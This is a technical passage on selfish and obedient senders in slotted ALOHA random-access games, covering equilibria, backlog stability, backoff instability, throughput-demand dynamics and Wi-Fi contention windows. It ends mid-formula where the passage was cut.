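In a 2008 asymptotic analysis, Inaltekin and colleagues found a Poisson distribution combined with a few Bernoulli ones. They also showed that costs can differ only to a limited extent in a large network, assuming that each sender's cost stays fixed as others join. If an equilibrium with everyone taking part exists at every network size, the break-even probabilities of successive senders must approach a common value, α, which is also the lowest in the network. All but a finite number of senders therefore have nearly the same cost, and together they produce the Poisson part. Each exception has a noticeably higher cost and adds a Bernoulli variable.

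When a very large crowd of senders with c = 1 shares a channel with one sender with c = 3, the probability of an empty slot approaches 0.5. The c = 3 sender has a break-even probability of 0.75, so it transmits with probability 1 − 0.5/0.75, or one third. The crowd makes a total of ln(4/3), or 0.288, transmissions per slot on average. The c = 3 sender delivers 0.25 packets per slot, while the entire crowd delivers only 0.144.

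Adding another sender with c = 3 breaks the equilibrium. The two senders with c = 3 would each have to transmit a third of the time, so both would be silent in only 44% of slots. Members of the crowd need at least 50%, so they would do better to stay silent. An equilibrium is still possible if one of the two senders with c = 3 is silent and everyone else takes part.

Inaltekin and colleagues proved that, at the equilibrium in which everyone takes part, the number of transmissions per slot approaches a limiting distribution if and only if its expected value approaches a finite positive number. Their proof also shows that if the expected value grows without limit, the actual number of transmissions does too in some series of ever larger networks. On a collision channel, almost every slot would then contain a collision.

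At the equilibrium, the load G can't grow without limit. Since 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), the probability Z of an empty slot is at most e^(−G), so G can't exceed −ln Z. As the network grows, Z approaches α, which is above zero. If the lowest cost is 1, for instance, the load can't settle above 0.693 however many senders join. It could grow without limit only if the costs shrank towards zero as the network expanded.

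### When each sender knows only its own cost

The surprising pattern in which a higher cost of failure leads to more transmissions reverses when costs are private. Inaltekin and Wicker (2007), in *Random access games*, analysed sensors that don't know one another's payoffs and have only beliefs about them. At equilibrium, a sensor transmits if its collision cost is below a cut-off and otherwise waits. Other sensors can't respond to a cost they don't know, so a sensor's chance of success doesn't depend on its own cost, and a lower cost makes transmitting more attractive.

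*Selfish Random Access* has an example with two senders whose costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Noise destroys a quarter of the packets sent when only one sender transmits. In the symmetric equilibrium, each sender transmits if its cost is below 0.65, which happens 48% of the time. In two other equilibria, one sender has a cut-off of 2.1 and transmits 88% of the time, while the other has a cut-off of 0.1 and transmits 10% of the time. Two senders with the same cost distribution can therefore end up with very unequal shares.

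Private costs seem more realistic for strangers, who rarely know each other's battery levels. The equilibrium with known costs also requires each sender to choose the exact access probability that keeps the others indifferent. But an indifferent sender gets the same expected payoff from every probability, so it has no selfish reason to choose that one.

Distance can serve as the private information instead. In *A Cut-off Phenomenon in Location Based Random Access Games with Imperfect Information*, Inaltekin, Chiang and Poor (2008) placed senders at random around a receiver that always decodes the nearest transmitter, an idealised form of power capture. Each sender knows its own distance but not the others'. If N senders are spread evenly over a disc of radius R and have the same cost, each transmits only when its distance is below

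R√(1 − b^(1/(N−1))).

A sender lies inside this cut-off with probability 1 − b^(1/(N−1)), exactly the access probability in the game without capture. The load is therefore unchanged, but every slot with at least one transmission now delivers a packet. With ten senders and c = 1, total throughput rises from 0.371 to 0.537. In a large network it approaches 1 − b, so at b = 0.01 the channel carries 0.99 packets per slot instead of 0.046. A low penalty for failure no longer wastes the channel, but the benefit goes to senders near the receiver, and in the ten-sender example those beyond 27% of the radius never transmit.

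### What a single slot leaves out

*A Non-Cooperative Multiple Access Game for Timely Updates* (2020) studies senders that want to keep their information fresh. It describes competition for spectrum as most realistically a repeated game, but analyses one round first because that makes the repeated game easier to understand. In the repeated game, the age of each sender's information depends on earlier rounds, and so does the value of getting a packet through.

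The game of Inaltekin and Wicker lasts a single slot, so senders can't take turns, reward restraint or punish a monopolist in later slots. It also includes no way for them to learn the right access probabilities. A sender that stays silent always gets a payoff of zero, however long its packet has already waited. The number of competitors is fixed, whereas in a network where packets arrive over time it depends on how many packets failed in earlier slots.

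## When the backlog of waiting packets grows without limit

Suppose new packets arrive at random, 0.3 per slot on average. Each belongs to a separate sender, which keeps trying until its packet gets through and then leaves. How often these senders transmit determines whether the backlog keeps clearing or grows without limit.

### Obedient senders with a fixed access probability

Start with senders that all obey the same rule and transmit with probability 0.1 in every slot until they succeed. When n packets are waiting, an average of 0.1n(0.9)^(n−1) of them leave per slot. The drift, the expected change in the backlog, is arrivals minus departures:

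D(n) = 0.3 − 0.1n(0.9)^(n−1).

| Waiting packets | Expected departures per slot | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.180 | +0.120 |
| 5 | 0.328 | −0.028 |
| 10 | 0.387 | −0.087 |
| 18 | 0.300 | 0.000 |
| 19 | 0.285 | +0.015 |
| 30 | 0.141 | +0.159 |
| 60 | 0.012 | +0.288 |

Below about 18 waiting packets, the backlog tends to return to four or five. Above 18, packets arrive faster than they leave, and each additional packet widens the gap. Random fluctuations eventually push the backlog past this tipping point. Lighter traffic only delays the failure. With arrivals of 0.1 per slot, for example, the tipping point rises to 35 packets. According to Goldberg and Lapinskas (2026), in *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols*, a fixed access probability is unstable at every positive arrival rate, and with probability 1 only finitely many packets get through.

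In a network with a fixed number of devices, the backlog can't grow forever, but it can get stuck near its maximum. El-Azouzi, Sabir and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling Slotted Aloha as a Stochastic Game with Random Discrete Power Selection Algorithms*, studied 40 devices that each hold one packet at a time. An idle device gets a new packet with probability 0.01 per slot and sends it at once. If devices retransmit with probability 0.1, the paper's drift formula puts the usual backlog between three and four packets. If they retransmit with probability 0.25, the backlog can settle either below two packets or with practically all 40 devices waiting. The tipping point between these two levels is below five packets. El-Azouzi and colleagues call such a channel bistable because it spends long periods at each level.

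### Lowering the access probability as the backlog grows

Senders can prevent unlimited growth by transmitting less often when more packets are waiting. If all n senders transmit with probability p = 1/n, the expected departures are (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which never falls below 1/e. The drift at large backlogs is then negative for any arrival rate below 1/e, about 0.368.

The senders need to know or estimate n. In 1985 the computer scientist Ronald Rivest proposed a way to estimate it from what every sender hears. Each sender keeps a running estimate of the backlog and transmits with probability 1 divided by that estimate. It lowers the estimate by 1 after an empty or successful slot and raises it by 1/(e − 2), about 1.39, after a collision. In every slot it also adds the expected number of new arrivals.

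These step sizes keep a correct estimate correct on average. When the load is 1, 26.4% of slots have collisions, so apart from arrivals the estimate changes by −0.736 + 0.368 = −0.368 per slot, which matches the rate at which packets leave. If the estimate is only half the true backlog, the load is 2 and 59% of slots have collisions. Apart from arrivals, the estimate then rises by 0.42 per slot while the backlog falls by 0.27, so the two converge. This control keeps the backlog stable for arrival rates up to 1/e, as long as the senders follow it.

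### Selfish senders who know the backlog

A selfish sender would ignore Rivest's rule if it could do better by transmitting more. In 2003, MacKenzie and Wicker, in *Stability of Multipacket Slotted Aloha with Selfish Users and Perfect Information*, asked what such senders would do if they knew exactly how many others were waiting. In their model, each sender arrives with one packet and leaves once the packet is delivered. Delivery adds 1 to the sender's payoff, and every attempt subtracts c, whether or not it succeeds. Waiting has no direct penalty, but a payoff one slot later is worth δ times as much, where δ is less than 1.

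Because the cost applies to every attempt, c here plays the same role as the break-even success probability b in the one-shot game. In that game, c stood for the cost of a collision instead.

A strategy is a function p(n) that gives an access probability for each backlog n. MacKenzie and Wicker proved that there is at least one equilibrium in which everyone uses the same function. How an equilibrium strategy behaves at large backlogs follows from comparing the payoffs of transmitting and waiting.

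A sender's expected future payoff approaches zero as the backlog grows. By symmetry, each of n senders has at most a 1/n chance of success in the next slot, and the backlog can fall by only one packet per slot. The discounted value of all future successes is therefore at most about 1/(n(1 − δ)). The expected payoff can't be negative, since a sender can always stay silent and get zero.

As in the one-shot game, the senders can't all transmit with certainty or all stay silent, so transmitting must be worth exactly as much as waiting. With the value of the future close to zero on both sides of the comparison, this leaves

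(1 − p(n))^(n−1) → c, and therefore n·p(n) → −ln c.

Selfish senders thus cut their access probability in proportion to 1/n, as central control would. The limit does not depend on the discount factor δ, although patient senders approach it only at larger backlogs. With δ = 0.99, for example, the future could still be worth about 0.1 to a sender when 1,000 packets are waiting.

The expected number of departures, n·p(n)(1 − p(n))^(n−1), approaches −ln c times c. If λ packets arrive per slot on average, the drift at large backlogs approaches

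λ + c ln c.

To get from drift to stability, MacKenzie and Wicker used Pakes's lemma, a standard result about random processes whose next state depends only on the present one. Suppose that such a process moves among the whole numbers from 0 upwards, can get from any number to any other, and doesn't cycle with a fixed period. If its drift is finite everywhere and approaches a negative limit, the lemma guarantees that it keeps returning to every state, and that the average time between returns is finite. The backlog is therefore stable if

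λ < −c ln c.

If λ is above this value, the drift is positive at every large backlog. Since at most one packet can leave per slot, the backlog is then unstable.

At c = 1/e, the limit is 1/e, and selfish senders can sustain as much traffic as senders under central control. With 0.3 arrivals per slot, the backlog grows without limit when obedient senders transmit with a fixed probability of 0.1, but it stays stable among selfish senders if c is between about 0.17 and 0.61. The selfish senders do better here because they react to the backlog.

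As the cost c approaches zero, the range of stable arrival rates shrinks to zero. At c = 0.001, the channel can sustain only 0.007 packets per slot. A high cost causes a different failure. At c = 0.9, the channel can sustain only 0.095 packets per slot, so with arrivals of 0.2 per slot the backlog grows without limit even though nine slots in ten are empty.

MacKenzie and Wicker treat c as a property of the equipment that depends on things like battery charge and transmitter power. A network could also raise c by charging for access, and some pricing schemes aim to keep queues stable this way.

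### Power capture and parallel channels

The same reasoning works for other receivers. At a large backlog, selfish senders add transmissions until the average transmission succeeds with probability c, so total throughput is c times the load. Receivers differ in how quickly the chance of success falls as the load rises.

MacKenzie and Wicker considered a receiver with power capture and senders spread evenly over a disc around it, with new random positions in every slot. The nearest transmitter gets through if the second nearest is more than β times as far away. For any given distance to the second nearest, the nearest is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle of that radius, so it falls within 1/β of that distance with probability 1/β². A slot with two or more transmissions therefore delivers a packet with probability 1/β², regardless of the number of transmissions.

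When transmitting costs almost nothing, nearly every slot has many transmissions, but the channel still carries 1/β² packets per slot. The table compares this with the maximum under central control and gives the cost at which selfish senders would reach that maximum.

| β² | Throughput as c approaches 0 | Best possible throughput | Cost c that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capture | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
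| 4 | 0.250 | 0.448 | 0.336 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.284 |
| 4/3 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.189 |

With β² = 4, a sender gets through only if it is less than half as far from the receiver as any competing sender, and free transmission still delivers more than half of the best possible throughput. Better receivers make aggressive senders less harmful and lower the cost needed to restrain them.

This model makes capture too easy, though, because it compares only the two strongest signals. El-Azouzi and colleagues object to capture models that ignore the combined power of the other signals. In their own model, a signal must be ten times as strong as all the other signals and the noise together, and each device picks at random from five power levels, each five times the one below. When the 40 devices retransmitted with probability 0.25, random power levels removed the second, congested equilibrium.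 At 0.5 the congested equilibrium came back, because with so many transmissions several devices often choose high power at once. Capture can therefore prevent collapse only if one signal is usually much stronger than the rest combined.

Parallel channels are simpler. If each sender that transmits picks one of q collision channels at random, a load of G puts G/q transmissions on each, and a transmission succeeds with probability e^(−G/q). Setting this equal to c gives G = −q ln c, so the backlog is stable if

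λ < −qc ln c.

Ten channels can carry ten times as much traffic as one, but selfish senders are no more restrained when there are more channels. At c = 0.01, each channel still carries only 0.046 packets per slot.

### What the senders have to know

The formula −c ln c holds for every equilibrium of the kind that MacKenzie and Wicker studied, even if there are several. But in all of these equilibria, every sender has the same cost and uses the same strategy, which rules out the monopolies of the one-shot game. MacKenzie and Wicker showed that no sender could gain by basing its choices on the past as long as the others use the common strategy, but they didn't explain how senders would come to agree on that strategy.

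The most important assumption is that every sender knows the backlog. When senders are obedient, engineers often use performance under perfect information as an upper bound on what less informed senders can achieve. MacKenzie and Wicker warn that this reasoning fails in games, where players sometimes do better when they know less. The limit −c ln c is therefore not necessarily an upper bound for selfish senders who have to guess how many others are waiting.

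Altman, El Azouzi and Jiménez (2004), in *Slotted Aloha as a game with partial information*, removed this assumption, so their senders don't know how many packets are waiting elsewhere. They compared the retransmission probabilities that selfish senders choose with those that a team would choose to maximise total throughput, and found that a suitable penalty for retransmitting can make the selfish senders' throughput equal the team's. El-Azouzi and colleagues extended this model and report that without such a penalty, selfishness probably leads to collapse.

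With two senders and one power level, the game without costs can be solved by hand. An idle sender gets a packet with probability 0.5 per slot and transmits it immediately, and after a collision it retransmits with a fixed probability. If both senders retransmit with probability 0.5, each delivers 0.25 packets per slot, and no other shared probability delivers more. But if one sender retransmits in every slot while the other stays at 0.5, the first delivers 0.333 packets per slot and the other 0.167.

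At the symmetric equilibrium, each sender retransmits with probability 0.79, and total throughput falls from 0.5 to 0.418. The probabilities don't both rise to 1 because two senders that always retransmit would collide forever after their first collision. The loss is modest because there are only two senders, and because each must allow for the slots in which both are waiting, since it can't retransmit more aggressively only when the other is idle.

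### Exponential backoff and Aldous's conjecture

Real senders often have even less information. In exponential backoff, a sender reacts only to its own collisions. After k failures it transmits with probability 2^(−k) per slot, so each collision doubles its average wait. *Instability of backoff protocols with arbitrary arrival rates* (Goldberg and Lapinskas, 2022) notes that Ethernet and TCP/IP use variants of exponential backoff, and that Google and Amazon recommend it to users of Google Drive and Amazon's cloud service.

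In 1987 the mathematician David Aldous proved that exponential backoff is unstable at every positive arrival rate λ if each new packet belongs to a new sender. If a channel is so congested that nothing gets through, packets reach their k-th collision at a rate of λ per slot and then wait an average of 2^k slots before retrying, so about λ2^k of them accumulate at that stage. Each transmits with probability 2^(−k), so together they add λ transmissions per slot. A stage takes roughly 2^k slots to fill, so after t slots about log₂ t stages are full and the load is about λ log₂ t transmissions per slot. With λ = 0.1, the load is 2 after a million slots and 4 after a trillion. Some packets do get through on a real channel, but Aldous proved that with positive probability the load still grows in proportion to log t.

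Aldous conjectured that no other backoff rule would do better. Such a rule is any sequence p₀, p₁, p₂, …, where pₖ is the access probability after k collisions. If the waits grow more slowly than exponentially, the senders overload the channel so badly that only finitely many packets ever get through. If the waits grow much faster, the very few packets that collide many times wait so long that the average time to clear the channel is infinite.

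Neither argument covers sequences that mix short and long waits. By 2004, researchers had proved that every backoff rule is unstable at arrival rates of 0.42 or more, but they had no proof covering every rule at lower rates. In 2022, Goldberg and Lapinskas proved instability at all positive rates for every sequence whose access probabilities never increase, and for most others. The remaining cases were sequences in which the access probability is almost always above some constant but occasionally becomes exponentially small. With such a sequence, the channel can repeatedly go quiet while nearly all the waiting packets are in the middle of a very long wait.

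Goldberg and Lapinskas proved the whole conjecture in 2026. For the sequences with recurring quiet periods, they found stages at which packets wait an average of W slots, and showed that a new packet reaches such a stage with probability at least W^(−6/7). Each such stage therefore adds roughly W × W^(−6/7) = W^(1/7) slots to the expected time before the channel is empty again. Since there are infinitely many of these stages and W grows without limit, the expected time is infinite, although the channel may still empty from time to time.

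All these senders are obedient, so instability alone doesn't show that senders are selfish. MacKenzie and Wicker's selfish senders face the same endless stream of newcomers but keep the backlog stable because they know how many packets are waiting. Other kinds of information can help too. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contention Resolution, With and Without a Global Clock*, list the known ways to sustain a constant throughput. One is to let every sender hear whether each slot succeeded, even if senders can't tell a collision from silence. Another is to give senders a shared clock, which lets them handle random arrivals at any rate below 1/e even if they learn only the fate of their own packets. Nobody knows whether senders with only that feedback and no shared clock could achieve stability with some rule other than backoff, though Goldberg and Lapinskas think they probably couldn't.

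### Why networks that use backoff still work

Ethernet differs from Aldous's model in two ways. A station drops a packet after 16 collisions, and Goldberg and Lapinskas point out that any such limit makes a backoff rule stable, though some packets are lost. The original Ethernet also allowed at most 1,024 stations. Each station sends one packet at a time and queues the rest, so no more than 1,024 packets can compete at once.

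The ranking of the backoff rules changes when the number of queues is fixed. Håstad, Leighton and Rogoff proved in 1996 that backoff is then stable at every total arrival rate below 1 if the average wait grows as a suitable power of the number of collisions. Exponential backoff is unstable above 0.5 when there are many queues. When every packet comes from a new sender, backoff with power-law waits delivers only finitely many packets.

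One sender can also come to monopolize the channel when the number of senders is fixed. In *Exponential Backoff*, Combes, Mathieu and Bonald (2026) studied senders that always have a packet, so backlog stability doesn't apply to them. Each transmits with probability p₀ after a success and multiplies that probability by α after every collision. If p₀ is less than α, two senders keep returning to equal footing in a finite average time. If p₀ is α or more, that average is infinite, and one sender holds the channel for long periods while the other hardly transmits.

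When the silent sender tries again, it collides with probability p₀, and each collision multiplies its average wait by 1/α. With p₀ = 2/3 and α = 1/2, it fails two times in three, and each failure doubles its average wait. Each stage therefore adds 4/3 as much to its expected total wait as the stage before, so that total is infinite.

In simulations with four senders and these settings, Combes and colleagues found that almost every transmission eventually succeeded, because only one sender was active. That sender transmits in two thirds of the slots, whereas four equal senders without memory can together deliver at most 0.42 packets per slot. Combes and colleagues consider this outcome desirable and call it implicit admission control. But the senders left out wait a long time, since after 20 collisions in a row a sender waits an average of 1.6 million slots, or 79 seconds if a slot lasts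 50 microseconds.

With more cautious settings, more senders share the channel. With p₀ = 2/17, which matches a common initial waiting range in Wi-Fi, and 1,024 senders, about 20 were active at a time after more than half a day of simulated traffic. Combes and colleagues suspect that this system is mathematically stable but would take far longer than the age of the universe to settle.

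## How senders adjust to one another and when the adjustment runs away

The ten senders that each wanted 0.03 packets per slot, and transmitted no more than they had to, had two equilibria, of which only the lower one was stable. A voice call has a fixed demand of this kind, because it needs a steady data rate and gains little from a higher one. To see why such senders sometimes settle and sometimes don't, suppose that sender i wants to deliver yᵢ packets per slot, and that all the others stay silent with probability A. Sender i delivers qᵢA, so it needs an access probability of

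qᵢ = yᵢ/A.

When the others transmit more often, A falls and sender i has to raise qᵢ. That lowers the others' chance of success, so they raise their access probabilities too. These reactions can shrink from round to round until every sender gets what it wants, or grow until every sender transmits in every slot.

### Two ways to meet the same demand

If two senders each want 0.2 packets per slot and use the same access probability q, they need

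q(1 − q) = 0.2.

This equation has two solutions, (1 ± √0.2)/2, or about 0.276 and 0.724. At the lower solution, 52% of slots are empty and 8% have collisions. At the higher one, 8% are empty and 52% have collisions, and each sender transmits 2.6 times as often for the same throughput.

Each sender observes how often the other is silent (1 − q) and resets its own access probability to 0.2/(1 − q), rather than picking a solution directly. The table shows two senders that update at the same time, from three starting values.

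| Round | Start at 0 | Start at 0.70 | Start at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.600 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.273 | 0.400 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.276 | 0.280 | 1 |

Senders that start at 0.70 come down to the lower solution, while senders that start at 0.75 are in deadlock after two rounds. Deadlock, in which every sender transmits in every slot, is the same collapse that free transmission can cause, and it is a Nash equilibrium here too.

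The higher solution separates the starting values that lead to these two outcomes. Near a solution, a small change in one sender's access probability makes the other change its own by q/(1 − q) times as much. This factor is 0.38 at the lower solution, so disturbances die out there, but 2.6 at the higher one, so they grow.

With N equal senders, the corresponding factor is (N − 1)p/(1 − p), which is below 1 exactly when p is below 1/N. Total throughput peaks at p = 1/N, so any demand below that peak has two solutions, one with p below 1/N and one with p above it, and only the lower one is stable.

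A demand above the peak has no solution. If two equal senders each want 0.3 packets per slot, more than the maximum of 0.25 each, their transmission probabilities rise from 0 to 0.30, 0.43, 0.53, 0.63, 0.81 and then 1. A newcomer can have the same effect. Two senders can get 0.2 each, but if a third arrives and also wants 0.2, all three end up transmitting in every slot.

### Senders with different demands

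Jin and Kesidis (2002), in *Equilibria of a noncooperative game for heterogeneous users of an ALOHA network*, studied senders that want different amounts of throughput. Each sender chooses a target based on what its application needs and what it is willing to pay, then adjusts its access probability to reach it.

In their two-sender example, one sender wants 8/15 of a packet per slot and the other wants 1/15. They get these amounts with access probabilities of either 2/3 and 1/5 or 4/5 and 1/3. At the lower equilibrium, if the small sender raises its access probability by 0.01, the large sender has to raise its own by 0.0083 to keep its throughput. The small sender then needs to be only 0.005 above its equilibrium probability to keep its throughput. At the higher equilibrium, the same initial increase makes the large sender add 0.012, and the small sender then needs to be 0.02 above its equilibrium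 probability.

In *Stochastic Loss Aversion for Random Medium Access*, Kesidis and Jin (2012) return to this example and report that a large set of starting points leads to deadlock, including some close to the higher equilibrium. For instance, if the senders start at 0.82 and 0.35 and update together, both transmit in every slot after six rounds.

Jin and Kesidis showed by example that there can be more than one equilibrium. In *Fixed-Rate Equilibrium in Wireless Collision Channels*, Menache and Shimkin showed more generally that, apart from borderline cases, any set of demands has either two equilibria or none. When there are two, every sender transmits less often at one than at the other.

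Senders share the successful slots in proportion to their odds of transmitting, so fixed demands fix the ratio between any two senders' odds. Moving from the lower equilibrium to the higher one therefore multiplies every sender's odds by the same factor, but no sender gains anything from the move. In Jin and Kesidis's example, the large sender's odds rise from 2 to 4 and the small sender's from 1/4 to 1/2.

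Adding up the access probabilities distinguishes the two equilibria. The sum is less than 1 at the lower equilibrium (0.87 in the example) and more than 1 at the higher one (1.13).

The higher equilibrium wastes the most energy when demands are small. If two senders each want only 0.01 packets per slot, they can get it with an access probability of 0.0101 or 0.9899, and the higher value takes 98 times as much energy. Menache and Shimkin showed that this ratio has no upper limit. They also showed that no set of fixed access probabilities can meet the demands with less energy than the lower equilibrium, so selfishness wastes no energy if the senders end up there.

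### Why low starts and small steps protect the network

Senders that start from silence approach the lower equilibrium from below and never overshoot it. As long as the others keep their access probabilities at or below their levels at that equilibrium, a sender needs no more than its own level there. A sender can start low enough without knowing anything about the others by setting its initial access probability equal to its demand, which is sufficient only if nobody else transmits.

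Starting at a higher access probability can also be safe. Menache and Shimkin (2008), in *Reservation-Based Distributed Medium Access in Wireless Collision Channels*, studied senders that compete with short requests, after which the winner has the channel to itself for a longer data transmission. They proved that the senders reach the lower equilibrium if every sender starts below its access probability at the higher equilibrium. In a simulated network with two senders, every run in which both started above the higher equilibrium ended in collapse. When only one started above it, the result depended mostly on the order in which they updated.

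The update rule matters too. On a plain collision channel, a sender that gets half its demand can meet it by doubling its access probability, provided the others don't react. When senders reserve the channel, this proportional rule is wrong, because requesting the channel more often also changes how much time is left for requests. Menache and Shimkin simulated three senders with equilibria at (0.51, 0.147, 0.080) and (0.75, 0.333, 0.2), starting from (0.745, 0.1, 0.05). Exact updates led to the lower equilibrium and proportional updates led to collapse. If the middle sender updates first, the proportional rule takes it from 0.1 to 0.35, above its value at the higher equilibrium (0.333), while the exact rule takes it only to 0.31.

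Small steps protect the network against mistakes of this kind. Instead of jumping straight to y/A, a sender can move a fraction ε of the way:

new q = q + ε(y/A − q).

Suppose two senders that each aim for a throughput of 0.2 have settled at a transmission probability of 0.276, and a burst of outside interference makes each estimate that the other is silent only a quarter of the time. With full steps, both jump to 0.8, and their next update takes them to deadlock even if the interference has stopped. With ε = 0.1, both move to 0.33 and then drift back. Small steps also reduce the oscillations that arise when all senders react at once to one another's changes. But senders that are already above the higher equilibrium, at 0.75 for example, still climb to deadlock, only more slowly.

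A maximum access probability also protects against a runaway, but how well depends on its level. If these two senders are limited to 0.9, a runaway stops there, and each delivers 0.09 packets per slot instead of nothing. They stay at the limit because each would need a higher probability to meet its demand. With a limit of 0.7, which is below the higher equilibrium, they return to 0.276 wherever they start. Choosing such a limit requires some knowledge of the demands.

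Senders in deadlock can also restart from low access probabilities. Kesidis and Jin instead tried random changes, letting senders sometimes act against their immediate interest. They measured how often the two senders from the 2002 example were in a small region around the two equilibria. With one version of the method, the senders were there 18% of the time when access probabilities were limited to 0.85, but almost never when the limit was 0.9. With another version, they were there 5% of the time at the 0.9 limit, hardly better than the 3.6% expected from choosing both access probabilities at random between 0 and 0.9.

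### When the quality of the channel varies

The quality of a radio link changes as people and objects move, and a packet sent over a good link can carry more data. Menache and Shimkin (2007), in *Efficient Rate-Constrained Nash Equilibrium in Collision Channels with State Information*, model senders that each receive a signal of their own link's quality before every slot. To deliver a fixed amount of data in as few transmissions as possible, a sender does best to transmit only when its link is better than a set threshold. If it transmitted in a slot when the link was poor and skipped one when the link was better, it could swap the two and deliver more data with the same energy.

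The overall pattern stays the same. Feasible demands have two equilibria, apart from borderline cases, and every sender transmits less often at one of them. Menache and Shimkin proved that selfish senders reach this better equilibrium under four conditions:

- The set of senders doesn't change.
- Every sender keeps updating, though not necessarily at the same time as the others.
- Each sender knows exactly how often all the others are silent and how much data its own link can carry.
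- All senders start from zero.

Menache and Shimkin also showed that senders at the better equilibrium reach the new better equilibrium after some of them leave or others join, as long as the demands remain feasible. They left open the case in which some join while others leave. Exact measurement is the hardest requirement to meet in practice, and they acknowledge that random fluctuations could move a real network to the wrong equilibrium. They suggest that a central manager may still have to detect this and step in.

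In this model, better information for one sender helps everyone. Suppose two senders each want 0.2 units of data per slot, and a packet carries 1.5 units over a good link and 0.5 over a poor one, with each kind of link occurring half the time. If neither sender can tell good links from poor ones, each transmits with probability 0.276. If only one can, it needs to transmit with probability 0.176, and the other's probability falls to 0.243 because it meets fewer collisions. If both can, each needs a probability of only 0.158.

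### When better information makes selfish senders worse off

Information can do harm when the receiver can pick out the strongest of several packets. Hsu and Su compared this result to the Braess paradox in *Random Access Game in Fading Channels with Capture*. In the paradox, a new road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver chooses a route selfishly. Every packet in their model carries the same amount of data, so a good link helps a sender only by making its signal stronger.

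In a simple example, two senders each transmit with probability 0.3, and a receiver decodes a packet if its signal is at least twice as strong as the other's. Signal strengths follow Rayleigh fading, the model engineers usually assume for cities. Both senders transmit in 9% of slots. If they ignore the quality of their links, the receiver can decode one of the two packets in 67% of those slots. If each sender transmits only in the 30% of slots when its own link is strongest, both signals are strong and therefore closer in strength, and the receiver can decode a packet in only 20% of the slots where both transmit. Each sender's throughput falls from 0.240 to 0.219 packets per slot. Senders that ignore link quality could each reach 0.219 by transmitting with probability 0.266, so knowing their link quality leads them to transmit 13% more often for the same result.

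Neither sender would give up the information alone, because whatever the other does, a sender gets more from each transmission by waiting for a good link. But its stronger signal also interferes more with the other sender's. Hsu and Su proved that equal senders with perfect information never do better under this kind of capture than equal senders with none. The same is true if a packet must be more than b times as strong as all the other signals and the noise combined, provided b is above 1 and the noise is low enough.

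The harm depends on the receiver and on how evenly the senders use the channel. In one example with b = 5, two senders have access probabilities of 0.58 and 0.088. Information raises the more frequent sender's throughput from 0.511 to 0.529 and lowers the other's from 0.0433 to 0.0430. With b = 0.8, where the receiver can decode more than one packet at a time, Hsu and Su's example shows no paradox. Signal strength doesn't matter on a plain collision channel without noise, so information makes no difference to equal senders there in this model.

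A very good receiver can also remove the risk of a runaway. Hsu and Su proved that if the receiver always decodes the strongest packet, however small the difference, senders without link information have exactly one equilibrium for any demands that total at most 1, so they cannot end up in a wasteful second one.

### When senders care about one another

Each sender's reaction hurts the others. *Stable Nash equilibria of medium access games under symmetric, socially altruistic behavior* (Kesidis, Jin and colleagues, 2010) tests whether some concern for the others calms the network, using the same pair of demands, 8/15 and 1/15. Each sender gives a weight α to its own payoff and 1 − α to the other's. A sender's payoff is the value of its throughput minus a charge for each delivered packet, and it is highest when the sender gets exactly the throughput it demands.

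The two equilibria that meet both senders' demands are the same for every α. When both senders have exactly what they want, a small change can't improve either payoff, so it doesn't matter how a sender weighs the two payoffs. But α does determine which equilibrium is stable.

| Weight on own payoff | Equilibrium at (2/3, 1/5) | Equilibrium at (4/5, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 | Unstable | Stable |
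| 0.42 to 0.58 | Stable | Stable |
| Above 0.58 | Stable | Unstable |

Fully altruistic senders therefore leave the efficient equilibrium and can settle at the wasteful one. For example, if two equal senders each want 0.2 packets per slot, a fully altruistic sender chooses its access probability so that the other gets exactly 0.2. When both have the same probability q, each resets it to 1 − 0.2/q. If both start at 0.30, they move to 0.33, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 and eventually settle at 0.724. If both start at 0.25, they move to 0.20 and then to 0, where each stays silent to help the other and neither delivers any packets.

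The altruists' sequences are the selfish ones with transmission and silence exchanged. A selfish sender transmits more when the other sender leaves it too few free slots, while an altruist stays silent more often when the other sender transmits too rarely to meet its own demand. Silence can therefore run away just as transmission can.

This result arises partly because the payoff leads a full altruist to transmit more when the other sender delivers more than it wants, in order to destroy the surplus packets. A sender that merely wanted to leave room for others would have no reason to do that. The thresholds of 0.42 and 0.58 are also specific to one pair of demands and one payoff curve. For two equal senders, the same stability test puts the thresholds at the equilibrium access probabilities, which are 0.276 and 0.724 when each sender wants 0.2.

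Altruism ends a deadlock, however little weight each sender puts on the other's payoff. A sender in deadlock delivers nothing whatever it does, so it loses nothing by transmitting less, and the other sender gains. Suppose the two equal senders put a weight of 0.8 on their own payoff, start at a transmission probability of 0.75 and adjust in small steps. They settle at 0.80, where each delivers 0.16 packets per slot. This is less than they want, but purely selfish senders with the same start would deliver nothing. If the altruistic senders start below 0.724, they still reach the efficient equilibrium.

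Even this limited benefit depends on demanding assumptions. Kesidis and colleagues assume each sender has complete, free information about the other's payoff. They consider only two senders, partly because sharing this information among many would take too much communication. They note that when information is limited or wrong, selfish senders can do better than altruistic ones. They keep the weight α fixed, whereas *CSMA Local Area Networking* lets a sender's altruism depend on how the others behave.

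## Selfish stations on Wi-Fi

Each Wi-Fi station waits a random time before it transmits, so it sets its access probability only indirectly. A selfish station can shorten that wait or avoid lengthening it after a collision.

### The waiting rule

A station starts its random wait once the channel has been quiet for a short fixed time, which is 50 microseconds in 802.11b, an early version of the Wi-Fi standard. The wait is a whole number of slots, each lasting 20 microseconds in 802.11b and 9 in newer versions. The station counts down by one in every idle slot and transmits at zero. If another station transmits first, the countdown freezes until the channel is quiet again. After a collision, the station doubles the range from which it draws its next wait, up to a maximum. After a success, it returns to the smallest range.

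The size of this range is the contention window, W. A station with window W draws a number from 0 to W − 1. Standards documents usually give the largest number instead of W, so the "31" of 802.11b means W = 32. Repeated collisions can raise W to 1,024.

The simplest way to cheat is to fix W at a low value and never double it. The average wait is then (W − 1)/2 slots, and the station transmits in the next one, so it transmits once every (W + 1)/2 slots. Its access probability is

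q = 2/(W + 1),

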